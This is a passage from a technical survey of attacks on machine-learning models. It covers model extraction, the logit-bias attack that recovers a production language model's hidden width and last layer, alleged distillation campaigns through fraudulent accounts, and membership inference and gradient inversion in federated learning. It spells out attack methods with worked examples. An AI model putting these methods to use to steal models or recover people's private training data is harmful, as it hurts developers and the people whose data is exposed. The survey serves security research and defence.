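The purpose also determines what counts as a good copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, contrast theft, in which the attacker wants a useful model, with reconnaissance for a later attack. They define three standards, where O is the original, Ô the copy and y the true label of an input x:

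- Accuracy is the probability that Ô(x) = y, for inputs from the task the model was built for.
- Fidelity is the probability that Ô(x) = O(x), for inputs from some chosen source.
- Functional equivalence means that Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input.

If the original classifier is right 90% of the time, a copy that corrected all its mistakes would have 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. That copy would suit a thief, but someone planning an evasion attack would prefer one that reproduced the original's mistakes.

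A copy's measured fidelity depends on the inputs used to test it. The basic path-finding attack on a BigML tree for detecting spam produced a copy that agreed with the original on 100% of random inputs but only 87% of realistic ones. A functionally equivalent copy can still have different parameters. In a neural network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out can leave every output unchanged, so an attacker could not distinguish the two versions with any number of queries.

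Jagielski and colleagues tested model theft on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their attacker sent it photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, and trained smaller models on its answers. With all 1.3 million photographs, the better of two copies had the correct category among its top five guesses 94.3% of the time, against 97.2% for the original. A model of the same design reached 93.7% when trained on ImageNet's free labels instead, so querying the classifier improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

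Queries were more useful when the attacker had plenty of images but no labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, 250 queries produced a copy with 88% accuracy if the attacker also trained on unlabelled images, and 53% if not. The original classifier scored 95.75%. The attacker in this test had the original's training images, which few real attackers would have.

Randomness in training also limits a copy's fidelity. A network's final parameters depend on random starting values, the order of the training examples and even small irregularities in how graphics chips calculate. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, an attacker with the original's exact training data reached only about 93.4% fidelity. Fixing the random choices raised this to 93.7%. On inputs designed to fool the original, fidelity was between 65% and 74%.

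### Detecting the queries

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study*, object that Tramèr's random queries would give the attacker away. A random input usually looks nothing like a real example. For an image classifier, it would look like static. The provider can compare queries with its training data, so each random one would stand out as an extreme outlier. Miller and colleagues expect that even bots sending ten queries each would be easy to catch.

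They argue for this but do not test a detector. The argument is convincing for images but weaker for a model with only a few features, because a random combination of age, income and loan size may well describe a plausible customer.

Attackers can also avoid random queries. Papernot and colleagues started from real digits because they had found that their surrogates learned nothing from noise. Their later queries were distorted digits, which a detector might still notice. They suggested spreading the queries over several colluding users but did not test whether this would avoid detection.

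The ImageNet attacker would be harder to spot, since every query is an ordinary photograph and none depends on an earlier answer. Jagielski and colleagues point out that such attacks bypass detectors that look for suspicious patterns of queries. But the attacker needs a supply of realistic inputs. Miller and colleagues note that in some fields customers cannot get them, and that this is one reason they pay for the service.

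The input-choice test is more useful to a provider than the contact test, which counts every customer as active. Sending existing photographs is similar to forwarding ordinary mail to a test account, but a line search produces a run of nearly identical inputs that few honest customers would send. Methods that recover a model exactly tend to need such unnatural queries.

### Recovering a neural network's parameters exactly

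Since training can't produce a perfect copy, Jagielski and colleagues also calculated parameters directly. Their targets had one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it is off while t is negative and on once t is positive. As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes.

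Suppose one unit is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), and the network multiplies its output by 3. The unit contributes nothing while it is inactive, but once active it adds 6 to the slope of the network's output in the x₁ direction and −3 in the x₂ direction. The attacker measures the slopes on both sides of the bend and subtracts, which cancels the contributions of all the other units. The differences, 6 and −3, show that the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker needs more queries to find out on which side of the bend the unit is active. After repeating this for every unit, the attacker can solve for the last layer with linear equations.

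For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test digits, and the attack took 150,000 to 600,000 queries. At 100,000 parameters, agreement fell to 99.98% and the attack took 1.2 million queries. The attacker needs the network's raw scores at very high precision, and Jagielski and colleagues say that altering or withholding scores defeats this version of the attack.

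Deeper networks are harder to copy because the bends from all the layers are mixed together. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) applied methods from code-breaking to this problem. The attack found the weights with a polynomial number of queries but needed exponential time to find the signs, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers removed that obstacle in 2024, and by 2026 they had extended the attacks to deeper layers and to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. All these attacks rely on raw scores.

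An attacker who sees only labels can look for bends in the boundary between two categories. In 2025, Carlini and others presented a label-only attack that does this in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo questioned that running time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). If a unit is on for almost every input, the attacker hardly ever sees it switch, and one such unit can block the attack. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes recovering the unit's parameters from later layers, which helps but does not make every network easy to copy.

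The attack of 2025 was also slow in practice, because the attacker has to work out which bends belong to the same unit. Chen and colleagues reduced this sorting from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute for 2,000 bends. Here is what they recovered from labels in August 2026:

| Network | Recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 64 units, about 17,000 parameters | Two layers and 26 of the 64 units in the third | 1.8 billion for the second layer, 4.9 billion for the third |
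| LeNet-5, a small image classifier | Both convolutional layers, with about 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion |
| Four hidden layers of up to 256 units, about 935,000 parameters | One layer and 238 of the 256 units in the second | 7 million |

The weights recovered from the first and last networks still lack their signs. The attack on the last network was also not fully black-box, because the researchers used its internals to find the bends.

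Papers from the following two months address some of the remaining restrictions. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) concerns the missing signs, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) concerns attackers who don't know the network's layout. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines exact recovery with training on the target's outputs.

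The number of queries would be a serious problem against a real service. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the 1.8 billion queries needed for the second layer of the smallest fully connected network would cost about $180,000. Sent one after another at a tenth of a second each, they would take nearly six years. The Instagram-trained classifier has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest network in these experiments, and Jagielski and colleagues copied it only by training an imitation.

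## Extracting and distilling language models

The methods that recover a small network's parameters exactly don't work on a commercial language model. They rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, which isn't possible when the input is a sequence of tokens. Commercial models are also far larger and have components that those methods can't handle. An attacker can still get other things out of a language model, and researchers use "extraction" for several of them.

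### Four things an attacker can extract

Suppose a company builds a mail assistant on a model that it rents from a developer. The company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text and that users don't see. An attacker might be after any of the following:

| What the attacker extracts | Typical purpose | Who loses | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
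| Parameters | Learning the model's design, or preparing another attack | The developer | Closeness to the real numbers |
| Capabilities | Building a competing model cheaply | The developer | The new model's scores on tasks |
| System prompt | Copying the product, or learning which rules to get round | The company that wrote it | A match with the real prompt |
| Training text | Obtaining private or copyrighted text | The people whose text it is | A match with a training document |

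Succeeding at one of these doesn't mean succeeding at the others. A rival's model can acquire the same capabilities with completely different parameters. Someone who has the system prompt can give its instructions to another model, but that won't make that model more capable.

To extract training text, an attacker gets the model to produce text it has memorised, such as the phone number at the end of someone's letter. This also differs from membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and checks whether the model was trained on it. Language models invent phone numbers and system prompts too, so the attacker needs some way to check that the output is real.

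### How token scores reveal a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to recover parameters from commercial language models. The attack targets the model's last layer.

To choose the next token, a language model first turns the prompt p into a hidden vector g(p), a list of h numbers. The length h is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by the hidden vector gives every token a score:

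z = W · g(p)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each prompt therefore produces 32,000 scores that depend on only a few thousand numbers.

Imagine a tiny model with five tokens and a hidden width of two. The attacker sees the scores in the last three columns, but not the weights or the hidden vectors:

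| Token | Weights | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| frog | (1, 3) | 7 | 6 | −1 |

For example, the score of "frog" for prompt 1 is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The columns for prompts 1 and 2 are not multiples of each other, but every score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. The first two columns can also be combined to build the column for any further prompt, because every pair of hidden numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the scores mix in the same proportions. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns needed to build all the others in this way. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker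 learns that the hidden width is two.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and calculates the rank of the resulting table. Rounding errors stop the later columns from being exact mixtures of the earlier ones, so the attacker computes the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and got the width right to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions, they concluded.

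### Recovering the last layer

The attacker can also reconstruct the last layer from these scores, though not in its original form. In the example, the attacker can take the score columns for prompts 1 and 2 as the weights. "Frog" then has weights (7, 6). The hidden vectors change to match, so prompt 1 becomes (1, 0), prompt 2 becomes (0, 1) and prompt 3 becomes (−1, 1). The score of "frog" for prompt 3 is still −7 + 6 = −1.

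In general, the attacker obtains W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, and so recovers the layer "up to a linear transformation". Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual language model design, no attacker can find W exactly from the scores alone.

No commercial service they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let users set a "logit bias", a number that the service adds to the score of any token they choose. With a large enough bias B, the attacker can push four tokens into the top five beside R, the token that was already the likeliest. If y stands for the log-probabilities that come back, each boosted token i satisfies

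z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose the bias is 10, and the service returns −0.5 for the boosted token and −2.5 for R. The boosted token is now 2 ahead, so its original score was 8 below R's. The attacker repeats this with four new tokens at a time. To find the width, the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

### What the attack cost, and what providers changed

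With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered at the start of 2024:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
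| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The estimates are for models whose last layer the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure.

The last layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. The model's width is more informative because it gives a rough idea of the total number of parameters, which developers often keep secret.

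OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing any request that combines a logit bias with log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out its score from the bias required. A provider could also add fake dimensions filled with random noise, which the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 dimensions wide.

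Finlayson and others found the same weakness at about the same time. But Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, and the label-only attacks of August 2026 still targeted networks of fewer than a million parameters. A competitor who wants a large language model's capabilities has more to gain from distillation.

### Training on another model's answers

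Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts, records the replies, and trains the student to imitate them. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the distiller can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

The most valuable outputs for distillation are reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, because the student model can learn from them how to reach the answer. Some developers therefore show users only a summary of the traces.

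Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some let others distil them too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek expressly allows people to train language models on the outputs of its R1 model, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Most leading developers of closed models forbid this (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*).

### The campaigns that US developers allege

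After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In a letter to a US congressional committee dated 12 February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI alleged that Chinese firms used "third-party routers" to bypass its restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models that month and said they had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

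Anthropic has given the most figures. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, the company accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, were larger again:

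| Accused firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the table can't be used to rank the firms. Alibaba's total covers some of the same period as the June accusation, so the two figures can't be added. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of new training examples because, by Anthropic's account, most of Zhipu's exchanges served to clean up replies the firm had already collected.

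In February, Anthropic said it had identified the firms from internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and the technical data attached to requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

If accurate, these details are good evidence that somebody was collecting replies systematically. But the logs belong to Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has a harder time knowing what happened to the replies afterwards, such as whether Alibaba used them to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen model. It may sometimes have had direct evidence, because it says that another firm, SenseTime, used Claude to write the distillation software.

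Linking traffic to a particular firm is difficult too. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese users reach it through resellers. Uren describes a large grey market whose customers include professors, students and hobbyists. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic has a stake in the matter. It competes with the firms it accuses and supports US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. It argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthened the case for those restrictions.

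### Replies and outside evidence

None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't answer a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

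The US government has backed the developers. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless" (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*).

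*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies may also have relied partly on information from the US developers, in which case their advisory is not fully independent evidence.

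According to Just Security, security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Microsoft, however, was a major investor in OpenAI.

Even if the campaigns took place as described, it's unclear how much they helped. Anthropic says its own research achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside. Many queries don't guarantee a large benefit, as the copying of the Instagram-trained image classifier showed.

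### Security attack, breach of contract or competition

Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but calls it illicit when a covert, industrial-scale campaign extracts a model's capabilities without authorisation, typically using fraud. Just Security goes further and treats it as a national security matter, arguing that a student model may acquire dangerous capabilities without the teacher's safeguards and that these capabilities could reach the Chinese military.

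China's Ministry of Commerce calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, so it considers the word "attack" a double standard. Elon Musk accused Anthropic of being "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", since US developers trained their own models on text scraped from the web. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Musk admitted in court that his own company, xAI, had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

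Just Security replies that copyright holders can sue American developers in US courts, and that scraping doesn't involve tens of thousands of false accounts. This is a good argument against the fraud, but it doesn't show that training on another model's answers is wrong in itself.

林 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends distillation as a way of learning but says that firms should answer for breaches of contract or privacy. Just Security calls it a novel legal question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and suggests that charges of unauthorised access may fit better because the distillers used false credentials.

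A taxonomy has to treat distillation differently depending on who is right:

- If it is a security attack, it belongs with model extraction as a breach of confidentiality. This is an odd label for ordinary replies, which the developer sells to any customer. It suits reasoning traces better, because the developer deliberately withholds them.
- If it is a breach of contract, the label depends on permission. A firm could send the same prompts to R1 and to Claude and train on both sets of replies in the same way, but only the training on Claude's replies would count as an attack. A developer could turn an attack into normal use by rewriting its terms.
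- If it is ordinary competition, distillation drops out of the taxonomy. Stolen credit cards and access keys would still be crimes, but they belong to fraud and ordinary computer security, like breaking into a server.

Recording the method and the authorisation separately would be more useful, because people who disagree about whether distillation is legitimate could still agree on what a particular firm did.

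### Four ways to collect the data

Whether extraction is passive or active depends on how the attacker gets the model's outputs:

| Method | Interference test | Contact test | Input-choice test | Protocol test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the last layer with OpenAI's permission | Passive | Active | Active | Passive |
| Sending prompts written for distillation through false accounts | Passive | Active | Active | Active |
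| Forwarding customers' requests to a rival's model | Passive | Active | Mostly passive | Active |
| Buying logs of other people's conversations | Passive | Passive | Passive | Depends on whether the terms bind the buyer |

In the protocol column, the rules are the developer's terms of use. The attack on the last layer uses random prompts, but the attacker chooses which tokens to boost, so the attack is active by the input-choice test. Asking a model for its system prompt or for memorised text is active by both the contact and input-choice tests.

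Anthropic alleges that over ten days Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward to Claude almost 300,000 requests that users had addressed to Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot then allegedly showed users Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers wrote the requests, so Moonshot didn't choose most of the content, though a firm has some choice if it picks which requests to forward, as DeepSeek allegedly did. Kimi's users were victims as well. One of them, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, had entered working passwords or keys belonging to several firms, and Anthropic could then see them.

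A firm that buys logs of conversations with a model doesn't query the model itself. Uren explains that resellers record their customers' conversations with US models and sell the transcripts to Chinese developers, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. The buyer resembles the eavesdropper on encrypted traffic, except that it gets the full text.

Developers find it much harder to detect distillation that uses conversations bought from resellers. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts that send similar prompts in huge numbers, but the conversations in a reseller's logs come from people with ordinary questions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls bought conversations an "elusive vector". Showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning still helps, because it keeps the full reasoning out of the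 reseller's logs.

The US agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make the replies less useful for training. A developer that did this would poison a rival's training data. This defence is active by the interference test, whereas the distiller's queries leave the teacher unchanged.

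## Passive and active participants in federated learning

Distillers and eavesdroppers study a model from outside, but in federated learning the attacker can be one of the parties that train it. Several participants, such as hospitals or phone users, train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Training runs in rounds:

1. A central server sends every participant the current parameters, W.
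2. Each participant trains the model on its private data, which changes the parameters slightly.
3. The participants send the server their new parameters, or just the changes. These messages are called updates.
4. The server averages the updates to get the next W.

Participants never share their data, but the updates they send depend on that data and can reveal a lot about it. An honest-but-curious party follows the procedure and studies whatever it receives. A malicious party departs from the procedure, for example by sending altered parameters. Authors usually call the first attacker passive and the second active. Contact with the system does not distinguish the two, because every participant has to send updates.

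What an attacker can observe also depends on its position. The server normally receives each participant's update separately, while a participant sees only the combined result, from which it can subtract its own contribution.

### Membership inference by watching

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used both passive and active attacks to find out whether a given record was in another participant's training data.

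Nasr and colleagues checked for an unusually low loss on the record and also used the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one number per parameter, which measures how the loss on that record would change if the parameter moved. Training moves the parameters to lower the loss, which pushes the gradients on the training records towards zero. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate the gradient for a record, and a small gradient suggests that the record was in the training data.

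The attacker trains a second neural network to judge whether a record was in the training data, using the gradients, losses and outputs from several rounds. This requires some records whose membership is already known. In the federated experiments, the number of known members was half the size of a participant's training set, which is a generous assumption in the attacker's favor.

Later training rounds leaked more information. A server that observed five rounds between the 5th and the 25th attacked one image classifier with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% when it observed five rounds between the 100th and the 300th. Nasr and colleagues explain that a model learns general features first and the peculiarities of individual records later.

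### Raising the loss to provoke a correction

An active attacker changes the parameters so that the model does worse on the target record x:

W ← W + γ · ∂L_x/∂W

Here L_x is the loss on x, ∂L_x/∂W is its gradient, and γ sets the step size. Gradient ascent raises the loss by adding the gradient, whereas ordinary training subtracts it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, its loss on x is (w − 3)², and training has reached w = 2.9. The gradient is 2(w − 3) = −0.2. With γ = 1, the attacker moves w to 2.7, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.09. If a participant has x in its data, the higher loss produces a larger gradient, and that participant's next training step pulls w back towards 3. If no participant has x, nobody's training specifically corrects the loss on x, and it keeps rising as the attacker repeats the step. A sharp correction therefore suggests that a participant trained on x.

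A malicious participant uploads altered parameters and relies on the server to pass on their effect, whereas a malicious server can send them directly to the target. The server can also isolate the target by withholding the other participants' updates, so that the target's copy of the model retains more about the target's own data.

Nasr and colleagues tested these attacks with four participants. Half the test records were members, so guessing would score 50%.

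| Data and model | Server, passive | Server, gradient ascent | Server, ascent and isolation | Participant, passive | Participant, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| Small images, DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Hospital records | 66.4% | 69.5% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 72.4% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

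Gradient ascent alone raised attack accuracy by 2.9 to 4.5 percentage points. The active tests used only 200 target records, so chance could explain a gap of that size in any one comparison, but all eight comparisons show a gain. The paper gives two figures for the passive participant's accuracy against AlexNet, 73.1% and 76.7%, which differ by more than gradient ascent added against that model.

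The attacker's position mattered at least as much as whether it interfered with training. On every dataset, a server that only observed did at least as well as a participant who interfered. Attacks by participants also become less accurate as the group grows, because averaging hides each member's contribution. The passive participant's accuracy against AlexNet fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

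An active attacker in federated learning still wants private information, unlike an attacker who sends junk to ruin a spam filter's retraining. The active attacker uses gradient ascent to raise the loss only on chosen records and does not aim to degrade the model for other participants.

### Inferring properties of the data

Updates can also reveal facts unrelated to the model's task. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied a model that learned to classify faces by gender. Their attacker tried to find out whether the people in another participant's photos wore glasses.

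The passive attacker needs some photos with the property and some without. In each round, the attacker calculates the updates that both kinds of photo would produce, trains a classifier to distinguish them, and applies it to the other participants' actual updates. With two participants, the attack perfectly distinguished batches of photos with sunglasses from batches without them. It could also detect when a particular person's photos entered the training data and when they stopped appearing. On image tasks, the attack performed worse with more than about a dozen participants.

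Text is especially exposed because the models in these experiments stored a row of numbers for each word, and a training step changed only the rows for words in the current batch. An attacker can use an update to see which words the batch contained. To test whether a review was in the training data, the attacker checks whether all its words appear in the same batch. This test finds every review that was in the data, but it produces more false positives as batches grow. On reviews of doctors, its precision was 92% with 32 reviews per batch and 62% with 512.

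In the active version, the attacker adds a second output to its own copy of the model and trains the copy to predict the property as well as the original label:

L = (1 − α) · L_task + α · L_property

The attacker uploads the resulting updates. The shared model then learns to separate data with the property from data without it, which makes the other participants' updates easier to tell apart. At α = 0, this is the passive attack. The paper's formula swaps α and 1 − α, which doesn't fit its experiments. Melis and colleagues found that the attack improved as α rose, but they tested this with only two participants and one person's face.

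They still call this attacker honest-but-curious. They point out that in cryptography the term restricts the messages a party sends but not its choice of inputs. By that reasoning, a participant who uploads parameters after gradient ascent could also be honest-but-curious, yet Nasr and colleagues write that only their passive attacker follows the protocol. An attack can therefore be active by the interference test but passive by the protocol test. A server that withholds updates from one participant breaks the procedure on either reading.

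Two attackers can also work together in different roles. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) describes a malicious participant helped by a server, which the paper calls passive because it only shares some information about the training. But if the agreed procedure forbids sharing that information, the server is also violating that procedure.

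### Servers that rewrite the model

Participants train whatever model the server sends, so a malicious server can send one designed to leak their data. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), the server follows the standard procedure except that it modifies the model's architecture and parameters, and it recovers exact copies of users' data. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) shows that a server can recover private text by sending malicious parameters, even when an update combines data from several users.

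Reconstructing training data from updates is called gradient inversion, and an honest-but-curious server can do it too. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) relies on language models representing each token as a vector. The gradient of a layer's weights is a table whose columns are weighted sums of the vectors that entered the layer. If the batch holds one token with the vector (2, 1, 0), every column is a multiple of it, such as (4, 2, 0) or (−2, −1, 0). The server checks each token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose vectors are weighted sums of the columns. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly.

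The method needs at least as many gradient columns as there are tokens, which can be a problem with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune language models with less computation and memory. Participants leave the original model unchanged and train pairs of thin matrices added to it. The rank of these matrices, typically between 1 and 64, limits how many columns the server gets from each matrix.

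Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, got round this limit by having the server interfere. On texts of 16 tokens, the passive attack became much worse when the rank fell below 16, while their malicious server still succeeded at rank 4. The server prepares the model as follows:

1. It gives each position in the text its own pair of very large numbers, which the model adds to the token's vector.
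2. It sets the early layers to pass the tokens on without mixing them.
3. It sets the LoRA matrices so that each gradient column is a weighted average of the tokens, in which the token at one chosen position far outweighs the rest.

When the update arrives, the server divides each column by a known factor and subtracts the large numbers, which leaves the vector of one token. At rank 4, each layer reveals four tokens, so four layers reveal all 16. The attack is less complete on large batches, and with 64 texts at once it recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

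The altered model is useless for its official task, but Sami and colleagues argue that users may not notice in time, because the attack needs only one round and phones often train in the background at night.

### What watching already reveals about language models

An attacker gains little by interfering when a passive attack already works well. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a membership test for an honest-but-curious server, similar to the vocabulary check above. The server runs the target text through the model and finds the combination of the participant's gradient columns closest to the resulting vector. If the difference is small, the participant probably trained on that text. Deng and colleagues report accuracy near 100% in most tests, using updates from a single round and models of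 up to 14 billion parameters.

By contrast, the survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large evaluation in which membership inference on language models mostly did only slightly better than guessing. The results probably differ because Deng and colleagues' server receives the gradient from one participant's current batch, which contains far more information about that batch than a finished model does.

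A participant normally cannot access other participants' individual gradients, but it can query the shared model. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that ordinary text generation was enough to extract training data, and that an attacker who tracked the model's changes during training could extract more.

### One malicious participant among ten

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a participant gains by interfering. The attacker was one of ten participants and wanted 100 secrets, such as social security numbers, from the others' data.

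Suppose an honest participant's data contain the phrase "SSN number for Alice is" followed by her real number. The attacker, who knows the phrase but not the number, combines the phrase with random numbers and applies gradient ascent to these decoys, which makes the model treat them as unlikely. The honest participant's training makes the real number more likely. The real number then stands out from the other completions, and the attacker obtains it by entering the phrase.

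Across nine language models, the share of secrets that the model gave a probability above 10% rose from 0–23% to 97–100%. At a probability of 10%, an attacker who asks ten times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing the secret.

Nasr and colleagues' attacker needed the record whose membership it was testing, whereas Al Mamun and colleagues' attacker needed only the text around the secret, because it raised the loss on alternatives to the secret. However, the second experiment favoured memorisation, because participants made ten passes over their data in each of 80 rounds, or 800 in total, far more than is usual when fine-tuning a language model.

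### Traces and defences

A passive attacker leaves no trace, so participants have to limit in advance what their updates reveal. One method is secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server learns only their sum. This removes much of the server's advantage over an ordinary participant, but the sum can still reveal information about the training data. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text from gradients that combined up to 128 texts.

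Differential privacy limits the effect of each record by adding noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number, ε, with smaller values giving more protection. In its basic form, if half the candidates are members, no membership test can be right more often than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit on an attack's accuracy is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.995% for ε = 10. If participants add the noise themselves, the limit holds whether the server is passive or active. Deng and colleagues claim that their attack remains effective under strong differential privacy, but near-perfect accuracy is possible only if ε is large or the guarantee covers something other than single records.

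Differential privacy that protects single records doesn't hide a property that many records share. Protecting a participant's whole dataset would limit property inference too, but when Melis and colleagues tried this with up to 30 participants, the noise stopped the model from learning.

Al Mamun and colleagues claim to get past differential privacy with a second attack, which they tested outside federated learning. It ranks candidate secrets by how sharply the loss rises when their digits change. But the true secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the secret was in the top 100, and the model's loss was 4.8, compared with 0.7 at the lowest noise level. The experiment therefore shows that privacy protection can make a model much less useful, but not that a meaningful guarantee failed.

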